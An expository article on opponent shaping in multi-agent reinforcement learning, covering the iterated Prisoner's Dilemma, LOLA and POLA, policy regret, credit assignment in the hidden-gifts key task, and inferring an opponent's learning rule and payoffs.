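# Opponent shaping: agents that account for how their actions train another learner, and what a single reward per action hides

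## Repeated games between agents that learn

In opponent shaping, a technique in multi-agent reinforcement learning, one agent chooses its behaviour partly for what that behaviour will teach another agent. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from numerical feedback, and most of its theory assumes a single learner in a world whose rules don't change. That assumption fails when two agents learn in the same game, because each is part of the other's world and keeps changing. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed what they believed to be the first method in this field that aims to steer the other agent's learning rather than just cope with it.

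### One game, played many times

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher reward whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both players reason this way, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

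A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given policy of the other player. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing policy alone. In a single play of the game above, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

When a game is repeated, a player can make each move depend on earlier ones. Researchers studied repeated games almost from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts how Flood and Dresher, in early 1950, persuaded a couple of colleagues to play such a game one hundred times in a row. The reward is the number a player receives after one action, and the return is the sum of rewards over a stretch of play. The sum usually discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward t rounds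 away by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1.

The best-known policy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move. In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), Axelrod and Hamilton used a model and a computer tournament to show how cooperation based on reciprocity can start among non-cooperators and resist invasion once established.

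Two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 in every round. If one defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it earns 5 in that round and 0 in the next, when its partner retaliates, and then both earn 3 again. Steady cooperation would have earned it 3 + 3γ over those two rounds, so defecting once is worse whenever γ is above 2/3. Defecting forever earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worse than cooperating whenever γ is above 1/2. Tit-for-tat is therefore a best response to tit-for-tat for patient players.

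Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, for any γ. Against a player who always defects, cooperating earns 0 instead of 1 and does not raise later payoffs.

These two equilibria are only examples. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that, by the so-called folk theorems, most games of this kind have infinitely many Nash equilibria, some of them very bad for everybody. Knowing that two agents will reach an equilibrium therefore tells us little about whether they will earn 3 a round or 1, which depends on how they learn.

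### How a policy-gradient learner improves

Most of the agents in this literature learn by policy gradient. The policy has adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, and the learner changes them as follows:

1. Play an episode (one complete play of the repeated game), drawing each action at random with the policy's current probabilities.
2. For each action taken, add up the rewards from that round to the end of the episode.
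3. Change the parameters so that the action becomes more probable, in proportion to that sum.
4. Start again with the new policy.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) write out the simplest case in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*. The learner keeps one score for cooperating and one for defecting, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. If the learner takes an action that had probability π and then receives a return R, that action's score rises by α·R·(1 − π) and the other score falls by the same amount, where α is the learning rate. When all returns are positive, an action's score rises every time the learner takes it, and the better action becomes more probable over time because its score rises more. Many implementations first subtract a baseline, roughly the usual return, from R, so that an action becomes less probable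 when its return is below the baseline.

A single episode is poor evidence of how good an action was, because the return after it also depends on luck and on everything both players did later. But the average policy update over many episodes follows the gradient, the direction in which expected return increases fastest.

### Why two naive learners end in defection

A naive learner improves its own return while treating every other agent's policy as fixed. In the notation of Foerster and colleagues, V¹(θ¹, θ²) is agent 1's expected return when the two agents have parameters θ¹ and θ², and agent 1 updates by

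θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ · ∇V¹(θ¹, θ²),

where δ is a step size and the gradient runs over θ¹ only. The other agent's θ² enters at its current value, as if it were a feature of the landscape.

Suppose first that a learner's policy is a single probability of cooperating, and that the other player cooperates with probability y. With the payoffs above, cooperating earns 3y on average and defecting earns 5y + (1 − y), or 1 + 4y. Defecting earns 1 + y more for any y, so each update lowers the probability of cooperation on average. Russell and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a whole population with a slightly different payoff table. The population converges to pure defection, whether agents keep one partner for the whole episode or draw a new one every round. Cooperation can rise if pairs stay together only when both cooperate, provided the population is varied enough at the start. However, a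 policy that consists of one number cannot reciprocate, so these learners could not have learned tit-for-tat.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, describe each learner's strategy with two numbers, the probability p of cooperating after the other player cooperated and the probability q of cooperating after it defected. Tit-for-tat is p = 1, q = 0. In their version of the game, a cooperator loses c and the other player gains a larger amount b. Let r be the other player's degree of reciprocity, p − q. If I cooperate slightly more often, the other player increases its own rate of cooperation by r times as much, so each extra unit of my cooperation loses me c and gains me b·r. The gradient therefore raises both of my probabilities when r is above c/b and lowers both when r is below it.

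When b is twice c, that threshold requires the other player to be at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Only one in eight policies drawn uniformly at random meets it. In their simulations of 2,500 agents with the same learning rate, forgiveness (q) collapsed first, and the population then moved to unconditional defection. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners fifty times, and these also ended in mutual defection. Their policies could respond to the last round's moves, and the gradients were exact, so sampling noise did not cause the defection.

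Selfish and short-sighted learning can produce cooperation, at least in a large population with enough variation in learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin kept the average learning rate the same but spread individual rates between 0.01 and 0.39, the population settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat that forgives some defections. The slow learners kept reciprocating long enough for others to benefit from cooperating with them. A pair of identical learners lacks this mechanism because neither learns more slowly than the other.

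A naive learner treats the other agent as part of its environment, so its environment changes each time the other agent updates its policy. The literature calls this problem non-stationarity. Cooperation that earned 3 against a reciprocating partner earns 0 once the partner has learned to defect, even though the rules and the learner's own action are the same. Each learner is fitting its policy to an opponent that is already changing. Meulemans and colleagues add that an agent's own actions help cause these changes, because the others learn from experience that includes those actions, and opponent shaping rests on this observation.

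### Ignoring, predicting, influencing

An agent can take different attitudes to an opponent that learns. It can ignore the learning, as the naive learner does. This has the attraction of needing little or no information about the opponent, but as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes, most such algorithms lose their theoretical guarantees once the environment stops being stationary. It can also predict the next update and prepare for it, or try to change what that update will be. In symbols, with Δθ² for the opponent's next update:

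| Attitude | What agent 1 tries to increase | How it treats Δθ² |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | V¹(θ¹, θ²) | leaves it out |
| Predicting | V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) | as a given forecast |
| Influencing | V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) | as something that depends on θ¹ |

The last two rows contain the same formula, which is why people confuse them.

*Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (Zhang and Lesser, 2010) studies two-player, two-action games in which players predict how their opponent's strategy will change. Each player computes where a short step along the opponent's gradient would take the opponent's strategy, then improves its own strategy against that forecast. Under plain gradient ascent, the players' average payoffs converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, but their strategies may never settle, for instance in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If the forecast step is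 short enough, the strategies do converge to an equilibrium, even if only one player forecasts and the other uses plain gradient ascent.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the equilibrium they converge to is mutual defection. Strategies in this analysis are again single probabilities, and we saw that defecting beats cooperating by 1 + y for every y. Replacing the opponent's present y with a forecast of its future y changes the size of that gap but not its sign, so a learner with better foresight still ends up defecting.

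To influence another learner, an agent needs a policy that reacts to what that learner does. The threshold from Wolfe and Plotkin's analysis suggests how this could work. Let b be 2 and c be 1. If my reciprocity is 0.4, an extra unit of cooperation lowers a naive opponent's payoff by 1 and returns 0.8, so its updates move towards defection. If I raise my reciprocity to 0.6, the same unit returns 1.2, and its updates move towards cooperation. My own gradient gives me no credit for this change, because it is computed with the opponent's policy held fixed and the gain arrives only after the opponent has updated. Foerster and colleagues added the missing term by differentiating through the opponent's next update, and two agents trained this way learned tit-for-tat in the game where naive learners had defected.

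### Older ideas about teaching an opponent

Economists studied how a patient player can shape others' expectations long before opponent-shaping methods differentiated through a learning step. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) consider a long-lived player facing a sequence of opponents who each play once but see all earlier play. The opponents assign some probability, perhaps a tiny one, to the long-lived player being a type that always takes the action it would most like to commit to. In every Nash equilibrium, a sufficiently patient player then earns at least close to its Stackelberg payoff, which is what it would have earned by committing to that action.

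*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains the result by counting how many opponents can be surprised. Suppose the long-lived player takes the committed action every time. Whenever an opponent thought that action less than, say, 50 per cent likely, seeing it at least doubles the probability that the player is the committed type. Starting from 1 per cent, that probability can double only six times before it would pass 100 per cent, so at most six opponents can be surprised in this way. The rest expect the action and respond to it, and six bad rounds have little effect on a patient player's payoff.

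The theorem does not apply neatly to the Prisoner's Dilemma. An opponent who plays only once will defect whatever the first player does, so a reputation for cooperating is worthless against it. Reciprocity can only influence an opponent who will play again, and the theorem's guarantee does not hold in general against long-lived opponents. Wolitzky's explanation is that such an opponent may suspect that the first player will turn on it once it starts to respond as desired, and good behaviour up to that point cannot disprove the suspicion.

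*Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2002) comes closer to the modern idea because the opponents in its model learn. The model mixes adaptive players, who adjust to their own past experience, with sophisticated ones, who forecast how everyone else will behave. Sophisticated players who are also farsighted look several periods ahead and "teach", choosing the course of play with the highest discounted value given how the others will adjust. Camerer, Ho and Chong estimated the model on data from repeated trust games and from contests in which players guess a fraction of the average guess. It described and predicted behaviour better than the purely adaptive model, and its account of reputation predicted better than an extended version of the standard type-based model. This is some evidence that people shape one another's learning, though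 it comes from model fit in laboratory games.

### Opponents, partners and who gains

Foerster and colleagues use "opponent" for any other agent in the game, including one whose interests largely agree with the shaper's. Much of the appeal of shaping comes from cases where both sides benefit. Meulemans and colleagues report that in earlier work, adding one learning-aware agent (one that takes the others' updates into account) to a group of naive learners often left all of them better off.

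The mechanism does not guarantee a fair split. Suppose again that b = 2 and c = 1, and that a naive learner has learned to always cooperate. If the shaper plays tit-for-tat, it also always cooperates, and each earns 1 per round. If the shaper instead answers cooperation with cooperation only 60 per cent of the time, and never forgives a defection, its reciprocity is 0.6, so the learner's gradient still favours cooperating. The learner now earns 0.2 per round and the shaper 1.4. Game theorists call this extortion. The learner keeps cooperating because 0.2 is more than the 0 it would get from mutual defection.

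## What one reward per action leaves out

A naive learner improves its policy using only its own rewards, which can be identical in two games that require opposite behaviour. In both games below, the row player chooses Top or Bottom and the column player chooses Left or Right. As before, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | X: Left | X: Right | Y: Left | Y: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
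| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

The row player's payoffs are the same in Game X and Game Y, but the column player's differ. In X, the column player earns a point for answering Top with Left or Bottom with Right, and in Y, for answering Top with Right or Bottom with Left.

Let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Right. The row player's expected payoff in either game is

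p(1 − q)·1 + pq·3 + (1 − p)(1 − q)·0 + (1 − p)q·2 = p + 2q.

Top therefore beats Bottom by 1, whatever q is. A naive row learner has a gradient of 1 in both games and ends up always playing Top.

The column player's gradient in q is 1 − 2p in Game X and 2p − 1 in Game Y. If the row player always plays Top, a column player that learns will move to Left in X and to Right in Y. If the row player always plays Bottom, the column player will do the reverse. The row player's final payoffs are:

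| Row player always plays | Game X | Game Y |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 0 |

The naive learner gets the best possible result in Y, but in X it earns half of what it could have had by sticking to Bottom. Its update is the same in both games, so it can't be right in both. (The method of Foerster and colleagues, which differentiates through the opponent's next update, produces different updates in the two games.)

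### What goes missing

Suppose the column player in Game X starts at Left and changes q by 0.1 after each episode, in the direction of its gradient. A row player that always plays Bottom earns 0 per round in the first episode, 0.2 in the second, and so on up to 2 in the eleventh, and it earns 2 in every later episode. A row player that always plays Top earns 1 per round throughout.

The reward for an action arrives before the opponent's update, and a naive learner ignores rewards after the current episode. Playing Bottom in the first episode raises q to 0.1, but the benefit appears only in the second episode. If the row player then tries Top, it earns 1.2 instead of 1, and the learner credits Top with the extra 0.2 that Bottom produced.

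The row player's reward also omits the column player's payoffs, which are the only difference between X and Y. Before the column player's first update, the row player can't tell from its own rewards whether Bottom will push the column player towards Right or Left. It has to know the column player's payoffs, or try Bottom for a while and watch how the column player responds.

Averaging rewards over time discards more information. Over the first eleven episodes of Game X, always playing Bottom and always playing Top both earn an average of exactly 1. An agent that saw only these averages would be indifferent between the two actions, although from the twelfth episode Bottom earns 2 and Top earns 1. The averages also hide the steady rise in Bottom's reward from 0 to 2, which was evidence that the column player was learning.

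Finally, a reward does not identify the action that caused it. This is a mild problem in Games X and Y. Each of the four cells gives the row player a different payoff, so if it knows its payoff table, it can work out both players' moves from a single reward. The total for an episode is less informative because it is only the number of Tops plus twice the number of Rights. From that, the row player can calculate how often the column player chose Right, but not in which rounds, so it can't tell whether the column player was responding to its moves.

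The problem is worse when several agents share one reward. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes one teammate doing something useful while another does something unhelpful. Both receive the same reward, so their contributions can't be separated from the reward alone. Agents learn more easily from individual rewards.

### No regret and half the payoff

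Regret, the usual way of scoring a learner, has a related defect. It is the gap between what a player earned and what the best single action would have earned against the moves the opponent made. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this measure loses much of its meaning when the opponent adapts. The comparison changes the player's actions but keeps the opponent's responses to the original ones.

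Suppose the row player in Game X always plays Top and the column player has settled on Left. The row player earns 1, and Bottom would have earned 0 against the same moves, so the row player has no regret. But if it had played Bottom all along, the column player would have moved to Right, and the row player would now be earning 2.

Arora and colleagues define policy regret to capture this. It compares the player's result with what a fixed action would have earned if the opponent had reacted to that action, so the row player in the example has a policy regret of about 1 per round. They also show how an algorithm could have very low ordinary regret without learning anything useful. It would repeat an action to which the opponent responds by giving every choice the maximum loss in the next round. Its ordinary regret would stay low because no alternative would have done better against those responses.

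Ordinary regret makes sense when the environment does not respond to the player's actions. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) contrasts weather prediction, where this holds, with the stock market, where other agents compete and react.

### Hidden gifts

In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2026) use an experiment to study the difficulty of crediting the right action. Two agents move around a small grid. Each has its own locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its door, and both agents earn another 1 when both doors are open. To earn the shared reward, whichever agent uses the key first has to drop it for the other.

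Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other agent has already used it and left it there, which is why Malenfant and Richards call the drop a hidden gift. An agent loses no reward by dropping the key after using it, but it gains none at that moment either. The drop leads to a reward later only if the other agent has learned to find the key and use it.

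Malenfant and Richards tried nine learning methods:

- an ordinary policy-gradient method with a critic (a second network that estimates returns)
- IPPO and MAPPO, which limit how far each update can move the policy
- COMA, which estimates how much each agent's action contributed
- VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, which combine the agents' value estimates into one for the team
- MAVEN, which adds exploration
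- SAF, in which agents communicate through a shared network.

All of them had some memory of the episode. Each method ran with ten random seeds, for 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel environments.

With every method, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random, although a single agent can learn to fetch a key and open one door. Agents trained with VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN stopped dropping the key. MAPPO and SAF agents learned to open their own doors but then rarely dropped the key. Four methods were also tested with extra inputs showing whether an agent held the key and whether its door was open, and none of them rose above the random level.

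Showing each agent its own last action did help. When the collective reward arrived, the agent then had a record of dropping the key. Ordinary policy-gradient agents now did much better than random ones, though their success varied a lot. MAPPO, QMIX and COMA still failed. In a further test with policy-gradient agents, showing one past action worked about as well as showing eight or sixteen, while showing two or four worked less well. Shuffling the order of the eight actions brought success close to zero.

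The reward itself did not change, so this is good evidence that the agents lacked the information needed to interpret it. Missing information is not the whole explanation, though, because other methods failed when given the same information. Malenfant and Richards suspect that the limit on update size in the PPO methods is the cause, but they leave the question open.

They then derived a correction for the fact that the other agent's policy, on which the collective reward depends, keeps changing. For agent j, the corrected gradient is

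∇ⱼJ = E[ ∇ⱼ log πʲ · Q + Ψ · ∇ⱼ∇ᵢJ_c ].

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which makes actions with a high estimated return Q more likely. In the second term, J_c is the expected collective reward, and the double derivative measures how one agent's influence on that reward depends on the other agent's parameters. The scaling factor Ψ is the reciprocal of an expected log-probability.

A simpler version, "self-correction", uses only the agent's own policy. The published algorithm splits the reward into individual and collective parts and adds a separate policy-gradient term for the collective part, so the agent no longer learns from a single total. It needs this split defined in advance.

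In longer runs of 26,000 episodes, policy-gradient agents reached fairly high success with or without a correction, and self-correction gave the lowest variance. Success rates appear only as curves, on axes marked up to 0.06 in the basic task and 0.6 in the long runs, so even the better agents often failed to open both doors. Reversing the sign of the self-correction term made agents compete for the key and reduced their joint success, which suggests the term does more than steady the updates.

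Malenfant and Richards also compared self-correction with two versions of LOLA, the method of Foerster and colleagues. Both versions eventually reached a median success rate similar to self-correction's, but they were less stable, and their medians over the whole run were lower than that of the uncorrected agents.

The mathematics behind the correction is weaker than the experiments. One step moves a gradient from the log-policy to the reward, which is not valid in general, and another equates an expected log-probability with entropy, though the two have opposite signs. Self-correction also does not model how the other agent learns, so the study is better evidence for the claim about credit than for any claim about shaping.

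### A long enough sum

A strong objection to this argument is that if the reward covers too short a period, the agent can sum its rewards over a longer one. The opponent's updates then happen within that period, so their effects on the agent's payoff are part of what it maximises.

Meulemans and colleagues make this precise with a meta-game, the longer game that consists of many episodes together with the opponent's updates between them. With M episodes, and with θ¹ₘ and θ²ₘ for the two agents' parameters in episode m, agent 1 maximises the expected value of

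V¹(θ¹₁, θ²₁) + V¹(θ¹₂, θ²₂) + … + V¹(θ¹_M, θ²_M).

The opponent's later parameters depend on how agent 1 played earlier. From agent 1's point of view, those parameters are a hidden part of the environment. If the opponent's learning rule stays the same, shaping becomes an ordinary single-agent problem with a scalar return.

In Game X, if the column player starts at Left, Top leads 10 to 9 after ten episodes. The totals are equal after eleven, and Bottom leads 13 to 12 after twelve and 29 to 20 after twenty. An agent that played the twenty-episode meta-game many times could learn by trial and error that Bottom is better in X and Top is better in Y. It would not need to see the column player's payoffs, because their effects would show up in its own rewards.

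An agent can observe its opponent's learning directly if its policy receives a long enough history of play, so the reward doesn't need to include that information. Meulemans and colleagues build their learning-aware agents this way. The same history can help the agent work out which actions caused which rewards.

Even an average can be enough if it covers the right stretch of play. Arora and colleagues take any standard algorithm for choosing among actions and make it repeat each choice for a block of τ rounds. At the end of the block, the algorithm receives a single number, its average loss. Suppose the opponent's behaviour depends only on the current action and the last m, and τ is larger than m. Over T rounds, the policy regret is then at most

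τ·R(T/τ) + T·m/τ + τ,

where R is the algorithm's ordinary regret bound. The first term is the cost of making only T/τ decisions, each of which lasts τ rounds. The second covers up to m rounds at the start of each block, when the opponent may still be reacting to the previous choice, and the last covers an unfinished block at the end. For a standard algorithm that chooses among a fixed set of actions, a suitable block length makes policy regret grow like T^(2/3), so regret per round shrinks towards zero.

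The block length matters a great deal. In Game X, ten updates against the same action take our column player to the same place wherever it started. If the row player alternates between blocks of Top and blocks of Bottom, it sees these averages:

| Episodes per block | Bottom, after a block of Top | Top, after a block of Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 22 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 44 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

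With ten-episode blocks, Top looks more than twice as good as Bottom, because each block of Top uses up the goodwill that the previous block of Bottom built. With 44-episode blocks, the averages correctly show that Bottom is better.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that punishes the player in every later round for opening with a particular action. The player can't know which first move to avoid and can't undo it afterwards. Richer feedback after the first move would also come too late, so the result is hardly an argument against using a single reward per action.

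A recent experiment strengthens the objection. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents' networks took the whole history of the episode as input. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed policy, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. The agents learned to cooperate under two training methods, including the ordinary policy-gradient learning that a naive agent uses.

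According to Weis and colleagues, the varied opponents forced each agent to adapt during the episode. The return that an ordinary learner already maximises therefore includes much of the opponent's reaction. When the researchers told agents at the start whom they were playing, or removed the fixed policies, the agents ended in mutual defection, although each was still maximising its own scalar return over 100 rounds. So a scalar return was enough to avoid mutual defection only when training gave the agents reason to work out whom they were facing.

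The objection is right about what a long sum of rewards contains, but it is less useful for judging how easily an agent can learn from that sum. The longer the horizon, the more the return depends on luck and on other actions. When an opponent averages many games into each update, any one action has little effect on that update.

### Signal and goal

"Reward" can mean a learning signal, the number an agent receives after an action and uses to change its policy. It can also mean a goal, expressed as a way to rank whole courses of play.

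Suppose the row player in Game X wants the highest total payoff over 1,000 episodes. That total is a single number, and it is much higher for Bottom (1,989) than for Top (1,000). A naive learner with the same payoffs learns to play Top because it considers only the current episode's payoff.

Similarly, in the key task, Malenfant and Richards gave agents a one-off bonus for dropping the key after opening their door, and joint success rose faster than with the normal reward. The bonus was still a single number, but it came at the moment of the useful action. Such a signal needs careful design, because when the researchers instead penalised agents for every step they held the key after opening their door, the agents seemed to avoid the key altogether.

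The losses in this section therefore come from the learning signal, the information that accompanies it, and the horizon over which the agent sums it. They do not show that a single number cannot express an agent's goal. Showing that would require preferences that no sum of scalar rewards can reproduce, and the main candidates are non-linear preferences over several kinds of payoff.

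## Finding out how the opponent learns and what it wants

The row player could tell Game X from Game Y only by finding out how the column player responds. In general, a shaper has to find out whether its opponent adapts, how fast, from which observations and towards what payoff. It can test each of these by changing its own play and watching what happens.

### Simple probes

To test for adaptation, an agent can play one policy for a block of episodes, switch to another, and then go back. Suppose the row player in Game X plays Top until the column player settles on Left, then plays Bottom for five episodes, then returns to Top. An opponent with a fixed policy behaves the same way before and after the Bottom episodes. A learner that raises its probability of Right by 0.1 after each Bottom episode will play Right half the time when the row player returns to Top.

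The comparison should use the first episode after the return, because five episodes later this learner is back at Left. Repeating the cycle helps rule out an opponent that was changing for some other reason. A fixed policy that remembers earlier episodes, such as one that defects forever after a single defection, still looks like a learner in this test. A learner that almost always takes the same action can look fixed, because it rarely tries anything else.

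The size of the change per episode shows how fast the opponent learns, and a mixed policy helps identify its learning rule. If the row player chooses Bottom three quarters of the time, the column player's gradient is 0.5 instead of 1. A learner whose steps are proportional to its gradient then moves half as far per episode, while a learner with fixed steps moves as far as before. A learner that best-responds to the last episode jumps straight to Right. But small steps are hard to detect, because near q = 0.5, a change of 0.1 between two episodes of 100 rounds is only about 1.4 standard errors.

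To find out whether the column player conditions on the row player's last move, the row player can alternate Top and Bottom every round. A column player whose policy is a single probability of playing Right gains nothing by raising or lowering it. One that conditions on the row player's last move can learn to play Right after Top, because Bottom comes next, and Left after Bottom. The row player can tell the two apart by counting how often Right follows each of its moves.

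The direction of learning gives information about payoffs, since the column player moves in opposite directions in Games X and Y. Suppose the column player earns *a* for answering Top with Left, *b* for answering Bottom with Right, and nothing otherwise. Its gradient is b(1 − p) − ap, which changes sign at p = b/(a + b), so finding that point reveals the ratio of *a* to *b*. It doesn't reveal their scale, because a gradient learner with doubled payoffs and half the learning rate makes the same updates. To predict those updates, a shaper needs only the product of the payoffs and the learning rate.

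In Game X, the first probe happens to cause no net loss. The row player loses 3 points over the five episodes of playing Bottom and gains them back over the next five, while the column player gradually returns to Left. But against the opponent in Arora and colleagues' proof, which punishes one opening move forever, a single experiment could cause permanent losses.

### Fitting a model to the opponent's actions

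Counting the opponent's actions is already a simple form of opponent modelling. The general method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed actions most probable. Foerster and colleagues use it in a variant of LOLA for agents that cannot see each other's parameters. Agent 1 estimates

θ̂² = argmax over θ² of Σₜ log π(uₜ² | sₜ; θ²),

where uₜ² is the opponent's action in round t and sₜ is the situation in which it acted. If the policy is a table of probabilities, the estimates are just frequencies. An opponent that cooperated 30 times out of 40 after mutual cooperation gets an estimate of 0.75.

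A shaper may have no data on the behavior it most needs to predict. If both players always cooperate, their history contains no examples of what the opponent does after a defection, so the shaper can't estimate the opponent's reciprocity without defecting occasionally.

The fitted model can also lag behind the opponent. Suppose the column player's probability of Right rises steadily from 0 to 0.4 over five episodes of 100 rounds. A model fitted to all five gives about 0.2, but in the next episode the true value is 0.5. Fitting only the latest episode gives about 0.4, but raises the standard error from just under 0.02 to 0.05. A lag can also reverse the sign of an update. In the earlier example with b = 2 and c = 1, cooperating increases the agent's reward only when the opponent's reciprocity is above 0.5. An agent that still estimates 0.6 after the opponent's reciprocity has fallen to 0.4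 will keep moving towards cooperation, even though cooperating now lowers its reward.

Foerster and colleagues deal with this by continually refitting to the most recent data. They tested the method in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could see each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to fit models of each other.

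One reason for the gap is noise in the fitted model. Another is that an opponent's actions don't determine its parameters, since the units of a neural network can be reordered without changing its behaviour. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) show in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that this matters because LOLA predicts a gradient step in the parameters. Suppose one model gives the probability of cooperation as σ(θ) and another as σ(2φ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When θ = 2φ, they describe the same policy. But the gradient with respect to φ is twice as large, and any change in φ changes θ by twice as much. With the same learning rate, the second model's predicted step is therefore four times as large when measured in θ.

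Zhao and colleagues' own method, POLA, limits changes in action probabilities instead of changes in parameters, so in its ideal form it works with any model that behaves like the opponent. Its opponent-modelling variant trains a classifier on the opponent's actions and updates it as new ones arrive. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where policies could use the whole history, agents with fitted models behaved much like agents with direct access to the opponent's parameters. In the Coin Game, agents with fitted models cooperated slightly less. The opponents in these tests were copies of the same method. Both LOLA and POLA still assume that the opponent's payoffs and learning rule are known.

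### Which description of the opponent helps

An agent may not need a full copy of the opponent's policy. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare four kinds of summary of the opponent, each computed by a network from the agent's own observations and actions. They train each summary to predict a different thing: the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, a future state of the game, or the agent's own future rewards. Another network learns how to weight the four.

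Used alone, each summary did poorly in at least one of the four test environments (simplified poker, a predator-prey game, a foraging game and a football scenario). The reward-based summary had the most influence in two environments. In poker, where the agent has to infer a hidden card, the summaries of the opponent's observation and of future states mattered more. The weighted mixture matched or beat each individual summary in three environments, but one summary beat it in poker.

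The opponents in these experiments did not learn during play, so the results are about recognising an opponent rather than predicting how it will change. A summary that predicts only the agent's own rewards could also miss differences that matter for shaping. Games X and Y can give the row player the same rewards at first, so the summary could predict those rewards without distinguishing the two games.

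### Reading payoffs from improvements

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. It usually assumes an expert that already acts optimally, but infinitely many reward functions fit any expert's behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. Changes in a learner's behaviour are more informative because they also show what the learner is moving away from.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the learner goes from a policy π₁ to

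π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α).

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following π₁ afterwards, including a bonus for randomness that α controls. Taking logarithms shows that α ln π₂(a|s) equals Q(s, a) up to a constant for each state. Subtracting the part of Q that comes from later rounds leaves an estimate of the reward:

r̄(s, a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ E[KL(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′))].

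KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the average is over the next state s′. The estimated reward may differ from the true one, but only in ways that don't change the optimal policy.

If the learner cares only about the current round (γ = 0), the second term disappears. With α = 1, a column player that moves to playing Right 73% of the time must value Right more than Left by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, which is the true difference in Game X when the row player always plays Bottom.

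The exact result requires both policies, the rules for how states change, γ and α. In a small grid world, the learner's score rose from −19.7 to 0.72 in one improvement, and an agent trained on the recovered reward reached the maximum of 5.68. In a harder test, the observer saw 1,000 state-action pairs per update and assumed the wrong α, but still outscored three of the four kinds of learner on average. The exception was the Q-learner, which estimates the value of each action. It averaged 3.99 and the observer averaged 3.65, a difference well within the spread of the ten runs.

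The learner in these tests faced an unchanging environment. A shaper is part of its opponent's environment, so it would have to hold its own policy fixed while watching. It would then learn the opponent's payoffs against that policy only. It would learn both of the column player's payoff differences by watching that player respond to Bottom and then to Top.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) extends the idea to learners that follow a gradient, as naive learners do. The observer sees the learner's parameters after each update, along with samples of its play. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the gradient is linear in the weights, so each update gives linear equations for the product of the weights and the learning rate.

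### Reading payoffs from a lack of regret

An observer can learn something about a learner's payoffs without knowing its learning rule. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) study search advertising auctions. They know the bids and the auction rules but not what a click is worth to each advertiser. They assume only that this value stays constant and that the advertiser has little regret, meaning that no fixed bid would have done much better than the bids it made.

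Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 10 more clicks and cost $20 more. If a click were worth more than $2, the advertiser would regret not bidding higher. Suppose also that a lower bid would have lost 10 clicks and saved $12. If a click were worth less than $1.20, it would regret not bidding lower. An advertiser with no regret must therefore value a click at between $1.20 and $2. If it may have up to $2 of regret, the range widens to between $1 and $2.20. In general, a value v is consistent with regret ε if

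v·ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every alternative bid b′,

where ΔP and ΔC are the changes in average clicks and average payment from switching to b′.

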